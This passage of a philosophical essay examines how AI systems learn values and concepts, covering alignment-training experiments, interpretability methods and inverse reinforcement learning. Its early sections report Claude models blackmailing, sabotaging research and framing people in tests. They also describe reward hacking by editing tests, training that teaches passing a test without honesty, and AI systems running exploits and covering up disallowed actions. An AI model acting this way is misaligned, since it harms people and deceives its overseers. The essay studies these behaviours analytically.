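Two further results support this diagnosis. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the prompt called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name, although it still misbehaved often. When the researchers added tool descriptions to the training conversations, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the tools had no use in those conversations.

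A name or a list of tools doesn't make blackmail better or worse. The model had very probably encountered the concept of blackmail many times, and in one of the published examples it wrote that its plan could count as blackmail before it argued for the plan. The safety examples fitted "how Claude behaves in a chat" and "how to behave" equally well, and the model seems to have learnt something closer to the first.

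### Passing the test

The obvious remedy is to add examples of the missing kind. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of *honeypots*, scenarios that give an AI a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant didn't use the unethical option. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three separate tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

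| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots with the right action and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The small improvement from 22% to 15% is surprising, because the training scenarios closely resembled the tests and every response in them was acceptable. To produce the much more effective responses in the third row, the researchers told the model writing them to think carefully, be open about what it was doing and oppose deception, then removed these instructions before training. These responses discussed why an action would be wrong, whereas the plainer ones had often just ignored the opportunity to take it.

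An assistant that leaves a rival's system alone could be following many rules. It might be refusing to deceive anyone, avoiding anything that looks like a trap, or doing the first task in its inbox. If it writes that altering the performance figures would falsify a record, the last two rules don't explain what it wrote. The stated reason narrows the possible rules, much as Devitt and Sterelny's "that animal species" narrows what a term could refer to. Like that phrase, it helps only a learner that already has the concept it uses, which here is falsifying records.

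But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The instructions may also have changed the tone of the responses and the choice of action, and the model may have picked up a general disposition from them. Differences in dataset size don't explain the results, which were similar when every dataset had 8,000 responses.

In the advice data in the last row, a person faces a dilemma, such as whether to get round oversight to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant discusses what to do. The data contained no honeypots, but three million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, so the format alone achieved very little.

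The advice data also helped on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour, whereas training on the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on audits unlike the tests. For example, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on honeypots and hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Someone looking only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved. The honeypots had taught the model something closer to passing this kind of test than to the honesty the test was supposed to measure.

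*Reward hacking* is a more active way to satisfy a test without doing the task. A program asked to fix software might change the tests so that they pass, and receive the same reward as for a real fix. The label is then wrong, and the rule "make the tests pass" predicts the rewards better than "fix the software", just as "whatever makes the button go down" predicted the judge's mistakes. Better explanations in another part of the training may not help much against thousands of such rewards. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would prevent reward hacking, and they think developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

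Their results come from a limited set of tests on one company's models, mostly not its largest. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic's interpretability team published seven months later, says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. So the success with the advice data is evidence that training can reach a broad concept, but not that it usually does.

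### The same examples, different values

If a network's expectations about AI characters affect how it generalizes, changing them should change what it learns. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. Neither the documents nor the stories contained demonstrations for the assistant to copy. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the documents remained when the researchers trained several models further by trial and error.

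A story about an AI that sets sensible boundaries with a rude customer has almost nothing in common with Kyle's affair. Presumably a concept like "decent character", which the model learnt from human writing, connects the two. The model generalized far beyond its examples, in a direction its trainers wanted. Such broad generalization is dangerous if the examples are bad. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to behave badly in general, as if it had inferred from a few examples what sort of character it was playing.

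After training on the documents, models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". A gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had learnt what Claude's values were supposed to be but had only partly adopted them as their own.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such documents more directly. After the models' general training, they trained them on documents discussing a *model spec*, a statement of how the model should behave, and then gave them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents had discussed.

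This is underdetermination in a working system. Both models had the same examples, so the difference between them must have come from what they had learnt beforehand. The result is also hopeful, because it means designers can influence the choice between rival concepts by explaining what the examples are for. This works because the model already interprets English using concepts fairly close to ours. A learner that had only seen the pedestal and the button would learn nothing from the explanation.

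Even with a language model, the explanation is only one influence on behaviour among everything else the model has learnt. A designer could explain at length why the nurse was right to tell her patient the truth, and the model could then discuss the point intelligently. But when it next has to give a patient bad news, it may still choose the words that will please him most, if the rest of its training rewarded that.

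## Can looking inside the network settle what it refers to?

A designer doesn't have to trust the model's answers about the nurse, because she can inspect the network that will produce the words for the next patient. Quine's linguist had only a speaker's behaviour to work with. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine what the sciences of the mind would be like if researchers could record everything in a brain and alter any part of it. Researchers can already do this with artificial networks, limited only by computing power. Quine thought that even a complete set of physical facts would not settle how to translate a speaker's words, and a network is a good place to test this.

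### How researchers look inside

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. To look for a strawberry concept, they might show the network a thousand pictures, half of them of strawberries, and train the probe to tell the two halves apart from the activations in one layer. If the probe also works on new pictures, that layer carries information about strawberries, though the network may make no use of it. A probe can even succeed when the network has learnt nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes one that could partly distinguish favourable from unfavourable film reviews using a language model with random weights. (The title refers to a dead fish that researchers put in a brain scanner and showed photographs of people. Careless statistics found brain activity that seemed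 to track the people's emotions.)

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained without labels, that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each set of activations by adding up a few of them. Someone then looks at the inputs that bring out a pattern, or *feature*, and gives it a name such as "strawberry". The name is that person's interpretation, and the inputs may not have included any plastic fruit to test whether the feature responds only to real strawberries. Sparse autoencoders also find sensible-looking features in networks with random weights.

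*Causal interventions* test whether the network uses the information it contains. The most common kind is activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as running the network on each of two inputs, then running it again on one of them with some activations copied from the other run. Suppose a network adds 27 and 64 by recording somewhere that it has to carry a one. If researchers replace that record with the corresponding activations from 18 plus 11, where there is nothing to carry, the network should answer 81 instead of 91. If it does, they have some evidence that they have found the record.

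### Too many explanations

Evidence of this kind may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how many by training a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons, and it learnt to answer "yes" when exactly one input was on. One algorithm for this is "either, but not both", which works out whether both inputs are on as an intermediate step. Another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which has no such step.

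They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that can do the whole job on their own, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step such as "and" or "or", and found 45,543 consistent readings, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had such matches, 159 in total.

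Two switches have only four settings, apart from a little random noise, so more examples would not have helped. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

Some of this multiplicity has nothing to do with reference. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, but a network may do the same job twice. That is a practical problem, because an engineer who deletes the circuit for pleasing patients may find that another takes over. The disagreement between algorithms is closer to Quine's problem, since it concerns whether anything in the network stands for "both inputs are on". It shows that current tests can't distinguish between the algorithms, but a better test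 might.

The problem may also be milder in language models. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion weights, using a task that required continuing a sequence shown earlier. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words, but circuits from either group generally worked on both kinds of words. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance, so much of the apparent variety came from the search procedure. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

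### Any algorithm in any network

Networks rarely represent one concept with one neuron. Before intervening, researchers therefore often use a reversible map to redescribe the activations in new variables, much as *a* and *b* redescribed a strawberry's ripeness and size. They then swap the value of one new variable between two runs and convert the result back into activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be as complicated as we like, we can find any algorithm for a task in any network that performs the task. The proof makes four fairly mild assumptions: the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are; different inputs leave different activations in every layer; every layer can still produce every output; and the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps.

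The theorem holds because a swap usually produces a combination of values that no real input would produce, and nothing restricts which activations the map converts this combination into. So the map can in effect compute the algorithm's answer itself and output activations that lead to that answer.

Experiments showed the same thing. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and later say that Kristi gave something to someone. The model has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a complicated map, interventions on language models with random weights matched this algorithm 100% of the time, although those models could not do the task at all.

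Geiger and colleagues recognise here an old argument from Putnam and John Searle that if we allow any mapping from physical states to program states, far too many objects count as running the program. Putnam's argument about cats and mats has the same form, since a contrived map reinterprets a network without contradicting the result of any intervention.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the maps, and most researchers allow only *linear* ones, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of activations. This restriction excludes gerrymandered combinations of activations, much as Lewis's appeal to naturalness excludes gerrymandered groups of objects.

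The argument for linear maps is better than the one for Lewis's natural properties because it concerns the system that uses the variables. Each layer of a network typically starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so the network can easily use information in that form. Concepts do often behave like directions among the activations, though *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that real networks seldom match the simple theory perfectly. Geiger and colleagues also describe an exception, small networks that memorise sequences by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a distance along that direction, which no linear map can separate. If a network stored "strawberry" in a similar way, researchers who allowed only linear maps would miss it.

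In Sutter and colleagues' experiment, linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely than complicated ones, and came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. This seems to support restricting the maps to linear ones, but the researchers admit that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. A method that assumes concepts are linear is also a poor way to test whether they are.

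### A variable the network doesn't use

Linear maps can mislead too. Suppose one direction in the AI's activations distinguishes real strawberries from plastic ones but has no effect on the robot arm, and an unrelated direction makes the arm pick things up. A linear map can combine the two into a single variable. If the designer swaps this variable's value between a real strawberry and a plastic one, the arm's behaviour changes, and she may conclude that the AI picks up strawberries because they are real, when in fact it would pick up either.

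Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, prove that such variables exist under fairly general conditions and find them in working language models. In one model, they found a variable through which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to determine whether the verb was singular or plural, although English verbs don't agree with gender. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a more plausible variable, which seemed to record the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Swapping its value changed the tens digit as expected. But when they deleted the two dimensions that contained it, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the variable played little part in ordinary addition, since the model could have had a backup.

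The deletion test caught an error that the swapping test had missed, which supports Méloux and colleagues' suggestion that an explanation should have to pass several different tests. Another useful check is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights, which removes some of the false discoveries that probes make, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. But agreement between methods is weaker evidence when they share an assumption. A linear probe, an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a linear map all look for directions, so they could all miss a concept stored in another form.

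### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by accepting that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is contrived, because the map lets researchers control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with inputs nobody used to find the map.

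In their example, a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. If she solves this by judging each pair and then comparing the two judgements, she should also manage a pair of arrows. If she fails with arrows, she was probably using a narrower method.

The contrived maps seem to fail this kind of test. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, interventions no longer matched the algorithm well. Geiger and colleagues also cite an experiment in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

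This is the most convincing reply to both papers, and a designer most needs prediction. If an explanation correctly predicts that the AI will accept a plastic strawberry, she can act on the prediction without settling any question about reference. But the new cases are a finite sample, so two explanations that give the same predictions about arrows and currencies may give different ones about a situation nobody has tried, as "green" and "grue" do.

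### One feature, several theories

Suppose engineers solve all these difficulties. They find a single feature that becomes active for both strawberries and convincing plastic copies, and they know exactly how it makes the robot arm move. They still have to decide whether the feature stands for strawberries, in which case the AI is wrong about the copies, or for things that look like strawberries, in which case the AI is right about both.

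Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. A probe can test the first condition and an intervention can test the second. The third requires a standard of correctness, which the weights don't provide. Cappelen and Dever similarly point out that saying the network misclassified the taped stop sign assumes that the network was detecting stop signs.

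Philosophers have discussed a biological version of the problem for decades. A frog snaps at a small metal ball flying past. Petersen (2020) explains in *Machines learning values* that the state in the frog's brain might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". On the last reading, the frog hasn't made a mistake. A complete wiring diagram of the frog would be compatible with all three readings, so choosing between them requires a theory of *content*, an account of what makes a state mean one thing rather than another.

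On a simple causal theory, a feature stands for whatever reliably activates it. This theory faces the disjunction problem, because a feature reliably activated by both real strawberries and plastic copies would stand for both, and the AI would not be mistaken when a copy activated it. If the training samples fix the reference instead, and nearly all of them were real strawberries, the AI is wrong about the copy. Two networks with identical weights could therefore represent different things if one had learnt from real fruit and the other from plastic.

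On functional theories, what the feature refers to depends on its role in the whole system. If the AI just puts whatever activates the feature on the pedestal, "looks like a strawberry" describes that role well enough. If the AI also expects the object to smell sweet and go mouldy within a week, "strawberry" fits better, and responding to the plastic copy is a mistake. But it is hard to say what counts as a mistake. As Geiger and colleagues observe, an algorithm that describes the network exactly would include its response to plastic copies, so by that description the network never errs. To call the response a mistake, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that the network follows only approximately. One justification might be that the larger system treats its response to copies as an error and tries to correct it.

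According to teleological theories, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, what a state refers to depends on what it is for. The frog's ancestors survived because the things they snapped at were usually flies, and a metal ball would not have fed them. On this view the frog's state is for detecting flies, or perhaps food, and snapping at the ball is a mistake. Training seems to play the part of evolution for a network, except that a plastic strawberry that fools the judge earns the same button press as a real one. If plastic copies were common in training, the feature's function was presumably to detect whatever convinced the judge. If there were none, detecting strawberries and detecting things that look like strawberries were equally useful, so the training history doesn't determine which one the feature is for. The designer's intentions could, but they are outside the network, as the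 training history is.

These theories differ on what the feature refers to, even given every weight, activation and training example. Looking inside the network therefore doesn't refute Quine. But it does let the designer predict that the arm will pick up a plastic strawberry, which may matter more to her than whether to call this an error.

### More ways to check

The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that there is a definite answer about what the frog's perception refers to, and thought this mattered less for more sophisticated creatures. Petersen develops the idea by imagining a frog with better senses. If it snaps only at things that are dark, warm and buzzing, "dark moving spot" no longer explains its behaviour. If it also leaves for another pond after getting too many metal balls, it is more plausibly looking for flies.

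An AI that could smell the fruit, cut it open and reject it if it was hollow would similarly be a better candidate for having the concept "strawberry". Building the machine this way is sensible, because the abilities that make "strawberry" the better interpretation also make the machine less likely to accept a plastic one. A better copy with scented flesh could still pass, but fewer harmful rival interpretations would remain.

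Petersen hopes to teach values in the same way. An AI that learnt from smiles, laughter, people's own reports and brain scans together might look for the one thing behind them all, happiness. He concedes that finding the right mixture of signals would be hard, and that with a very capable AI we might get only one attempt. The method also needs the signals to conflict when something is wrong, as the smell and colour of plastic fruit do. But a patient whose nurse has lied to him about his diagnosis may smile, thank her sincerely and sleep better that night, with no conflict among the signals.

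## Can human behaviour show what humans value?

A patient who never finds out that his nurse lied can't say that he would have preferred the truth. But he may have shown that preference elsewhere, for example by paying for a scan whose result he dreaded, or by leaving a doctor who had hidden something from him. A machine might learn people's values by observing choices like these, without a teacher labelling them.

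### Working backwards from choices

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a *reward function*, a rule that awards points for each action in each situation. The system then learns a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns as many points as possible over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with a policy that someone already follows and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

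Economists independently developed methods very similar to inverse reinforcement learning, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

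A reward function is more useful than a copy of the behaviour when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which a simulated four-legged robot learnt to walk from demonstrations, and researchers then disabled two of its legs. A method whose reward depended on the original body failed completely, while one designed to recover a more general reward let the robot develop a new way of crawling.

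### Several rewards can fit one policy

Suppose a driver takes the coast road 73% of the time and the motorway 27%. In the standard model of a person who makes some mistakes, the odds of choosing one option over another are e^(βd), where d is the difference in reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The odds here are 2.7 to 1, so βd = 1. These choices fit a driver who prefers the coast by one point with β = 1, and equally one who prefers it by ten points with β = 0.1. As *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, behaviour in this model depends only on the product βd.

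The ambiguity is harmless for a helper choosing a route for this driver, because the coast road is better either way. It could be harmful if the helper had to weigh the driver's preference against a passenger's. If the driver took the coast road every time, we would know that he preferred it but not by how much, so occasional mistakes make a person's values easier to measure.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible even with unlimited data. One family of these comes from *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Φ can be almost any function of the situation, and γ is the discount, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. If γ is 0.9, a walker might gain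 9 points on entering a park and lose 10 on leaving it one step later. The discounted loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which cancels the gain, so she walks exactly as someone with no feelings about the park would.

Other rival reward functions differ in how they divide reward among the possible results of an action. Suppose a man takes a bus that is late half the time. He might get 4 points when it is on time and 0 when it is late, or the reverse. Both rewards average 2 points a trip, so they predict the same choices between the bus and a taxi. If the bus then starts running on time every day, a trip is worth 4 points under one reward and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the world starts to work differently, rewards that fitted the old behaviour can differ without limit in the value they now give an action.

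Behaviour also tells us little about how a person values situations she never enters. If she always chooses optimally and has never been to the opera, we can infer from her choices that going wasn't worth it, but almost nothing about how she would value what happens there.

Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the standard models, none of this matters as long as the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learnt it, but that a good result isn't guaranteed in a new one. Watching the same person in two environments can help. If the bus had been on time 90% of the time for a month, its average value would have been 3.6 points under one reward and 0.4 under the other, and the man's choices would probably have shown which reward was his.

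All these results assume that we know how a person gets from values to choices. If a woman buys a useless remedy, an observer who thinks she knows it is useless will infer that she likes the taste. A man who takes the bus because he can't afford a taxi will seem to prefer buses. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learnt reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. Skalse and Abate prove that even a mild error about how someone discounts the future, or about how the environment works, can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Learning how people choose at the same time as what they want would help, but the same observations would then have to determine both.

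### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. The reward R represents what she wants, and the *planner* p turns any reward into a policy, with all her skill, biases and weaknesses included. If π is the policy she actually follows, a pair fits her behaviour when

p(R) = π.

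Even if the observer knows the human's policy π completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise, π doesn't reveal her reward. Every reward fits π, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Observing her in more environments doesn't help, since π already covers them all.

Suppose a man at a buffet always picks cake over fruit, and a helper wants to give him what he values.

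| Planner | Reward | What the helper should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Cake 1, fruit −1 | Cake |
| Picks the worst option | Cake −1, fruit 1 | Fruit |
| Picks cake whatever the reward | Cake 0, fruit 0 | Either |

A man who wants fruit but keeps giving in to temptation is quite ordinary, whereas a planner that always picks the worst option sounds absurd. A helper should probably bring the man fruit too.

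The helper can't play safe either. A plan's *regret* is how much less reward it earns than the best plan would. If the man really wants fruit and the helper brings cake, he gets −1 instead of 1, so the regret is 2, the worst possible. A helper who tosses a coin gives him 0 on average, a regret of 1 whichever food he wants, and no other plan guarantees a lower regret. In general, for any plan there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 for an agent that sees a corrupted version of its reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to a helper that sees only behaviour. A reviewer for the conference NeurIPS (2018) therefore found little new in this part of the argument, and thought the paper's real contribution was what it showed about simplicity.

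### Do simpler explanations win?

A preference for simplicity may not rule out a planner that ignores its input. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by program length and find three very short *degenerate* pairs of planner and reward function.

- An indifferent planner produces π whatever the reward, and the reward is always zero.
- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.
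- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

At the buffet, the greedy pair seems to describe an ordinary liking for cake, but if we apply it to the man's whole life, it implies that he wanted to leave his umbrella on the train.

Suppose the shortest program for the man's policy, which covers everything he would ever do, is a million bits long. Any planner and reward that fit his behaviour can be turned into a program for that policy by applying the planner to the reward, which might take 10 more bits. So no such pair can be shorter than 999,990 bits, or it would give a shorter program for the policy. We can also build a pair by wrapping the policy in an indifferent planner and adding a zero reward, for perhaps 20 more bits. That pair has at most 1,000,020 bits, within 30 of the shortest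 possible. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs are just as easy to build.

A short pair with the opposite values also fits the same behaviour. The planner −p treats any reward as p would treat its negative, so −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. If a man wants company and is clumsy at finding it, the reversed pair describes him as wanting solitude and being equally clumsy at finding that. Two minus signs turn either description into the other, so their lengths are nearly equal.

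Counting running time as well as length makes little difference. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy, and the other two degenerate pairs can also be fast if the planner can read the program that computes the reward.

### What the argument proves

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair is the single symbol 0 and the program for every other pair is enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if building the degenerate and reversed pairs from any other pair adds at most c bits.

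| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward fits the behaviour, given some planner | Proved |
| Any plan risks at least half the worst possible regret | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| The reversed pair is within c bits of the true pair | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| The true pair is not close to the shortest | Conjecture |

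The constant c is plausibly small, because negating a function or finding the largest of a few numbers takes very little code in ordinary languages, but nobody has shown how small. The NeurIPS reviewer complained that the submitted version gave no upper limit for a similar constant, and the final version gives no figure for c. As with "strawberry", a few bits could be enough for a simplicity prior to give the true pair much more weight than the reversed one, or much less. Which pair got more weight would depend on whether the language had a shorter way to write "pick the largest" or "pick the smallest", not on anything about the man.

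The conjecture is the weakest step. All three degenerate pairs contain the policy, so if the shortest way to compute the man's policy is to run his real planner on his real reward, each degenerate pair contains the true pair and is slightly longer than it. Showing that human values and biases are complicated doesn't rule this out, because human behaviour is complicated too.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair needs information that the behaviour lacks. One example involves *anchoring*, a bias in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true pair has to specify how much of the price people would pay for chocolate came from bias and how much came from liking chocolate. People don't agree on how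 to make such divisions. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambling was rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

This is decent evidence for the conjecture. If two careful observers can divide the same behaviour differently, the behaviour probably doesn't contain a simple instruction for dividing it. The shortest program for a person also probably wouldn't have one part for wanting and another for planning, since brains did not evolve to be easily separated into those parts.

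Two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour but recommend opposite things to a machine that tries to satisfy them. A commenter on Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two examples. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may not really want it, so the kindest help would be to wean her off it. By similar reasoning, someone who has never tried heroin may be making a mistake, since people who try it then behave as if they want it. Good theories in physics also have needlessly complicated twins that make the same predictions. Armstrong gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires, but engineers could use that theory without harm.

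### Asking him, or reading his brain

Asking the man whether he would rather have had fruit does not get around the theorem, because his answer is also behaviour, and π already includes everything he would say to any question. If he says "I wish I'd chosen the fruit", he may be admitting to a weakness, or he may love cake and like to sound virtuous.

In practice, people's testimony about their values is excellent evidence, because we assume that people usually mean what they say. This assumption is reasonable, but their behaviour alone can't establish it. It must also allow for exceptions, since even the order of questions can change people's answers.

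Evidence from inside the head contains information that π does not, so it might succeed where behaviour fails. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens, and she bets that her hand is better. If she wants Bob's money, she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to charm him by losing, she has judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, but the bet fits both. Someone who could read the procedure in her head would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she bet because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

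That works only if the reader knows which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents winning. Inspecting a neural network likewise did not settle what its internal states mean. In an online exchange, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would solve the problem, and guessed that he would say no unless there was also a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases off the model. Having the model is still much better than having only Alice's bets, because there are probably far fewer rules that explain her procedure in natural terms than rules that merely fit her bets.

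### Excluding bad planners

Another possible solution is to accept only pairs of planner and reward that count as goal-directed. Requiring rewards to concern outcomes, such as having eaten cake, would exclude the reward for "whatever he does". Limiting the planner's length would exclude the indifferent planner, because it contains the entire policy.

Such rules are useful, but each still allows pairs similar to the ones it excludes. Limiting only the planner's length allows the greedy pair, whose complexity is all in the reward. Requiring the planner and reward to have similar lengths allows a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann think most proposals of this kind come from a wish to avoid their result, not from an understanding of planners and rewards. That may be true, but a rule can be right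 even if someone chose it for its consequences.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, offers a more principled measure. It adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning that models people as more likely to take an action the more reward it brings. If we score each possible reward by how well this model predicts the man's behaviour, "wants cake" scores higher than both "wants nothing" and "wants fruit but picks the worst option". But it also scores higher than "wants fruit but gives in to temptation", which may be the truth. A measure like this is better suited to testing whether a system pursues any goal than to finding the goal of someone who often fails. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises problems for definitions of goal-directedness based on behaviour and for those based on internal mechanisms.

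### Why people manage it

People routinely infer what others want, and they often agree. When a friend runs for a bus and misses it, nobody concludes that she wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake.

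In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong contrasts this with Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because doing so helps us predict it. For example, a chess player can predict a computer's next move by supposing that it wants to win. But an account of a person's desires that predicts her behaviour perfectly may be useless to someone who wants to help her.

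A commenter on Armstrong's *Is my result wrong* objects that the framework gives people a property called "values" without connecting it to anything observable. In such a model, no evidence could show that humans don't value paperclips. This description is fair, but it restates the result more than it refutes it. A friend's disappointed face counts as evidence about what she wanted because of assumptions that people share.

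The missing information may be small in any one case. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* describes someone who names a price for chocolate after hearing a random number. The number may bias her, or she may get some satisfaction from naming a price close to it. With one further complication, six combinations of preferences and biases produce the same behaviour, so identifying the true one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, extra bits. More experiments of the same sort don't supply those bits, because each new result also fits a suitably adjusted account in which she is fully rational.

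A few general assumptions would supply many such bits. One is that people usually do better than chance by their own standards, which rules out the reversed pairs. A language model is trained on many explanations of why people did things, so it has probably already learned most of our shared assumptions. But its training data also includes advertisements and excuses, and where people disagree about what is rational, there may be no shared assumption for it to learn.

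Overestimating how rational people are is dangerous, and so is underestimating it. Suppose an AI sells people things by manipulating them. If it assumes they are always rational, it will take their purchases as evidence that they wanted the goods, and mistake its manipulation for good service. If it assumes they often act against their own interests, it has a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from him. The nurse who lied about the diagnosis could defend herself in the same way, by saying that her patient's wish to know was a mistake and that he really wanted to sleep.

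## Is there anything definite for value words to refer to?

The nurse who lied says she treated her patient well, and her critics say she didn't. If "treats people well" works like "water", one side is wrong, because the phrase refers to something whose nature people can investigate. Chemists investigated water and found that it is H₂O, but it is much less clear what anyone would find by investigating good treatment, or who is qualified to do it.

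Sayre-McCord (1997), in *Good on Twin Earth*, points out that people don't defer to scientists about what "good" refers to. They change their view of what is good when their moral theory changes, and findings from biology or psychology count only if the moral theory makes them relevant. He suggests that "good" refers to a kind that matters for moral purposes, whereas H₂O is a kind that matters for causal explanation. This seems to describe accurately how people argue about morality, but it offers little help to a learner that doesn't have a moral theory yet.

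### A cluster of human goods

Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988) offers value words a referent more like the one "water" has in H₂O. On his theory, a word refers to a property if the property *regulates* its use, meaning that causes of some kind tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These causes can include ways of recognising easy cases, beliefs that people pass on, and deference to experts. People can still make large mistakes. Newtonian physicists, for example, were badly wrong about space and time but were still talking about mass and energy.

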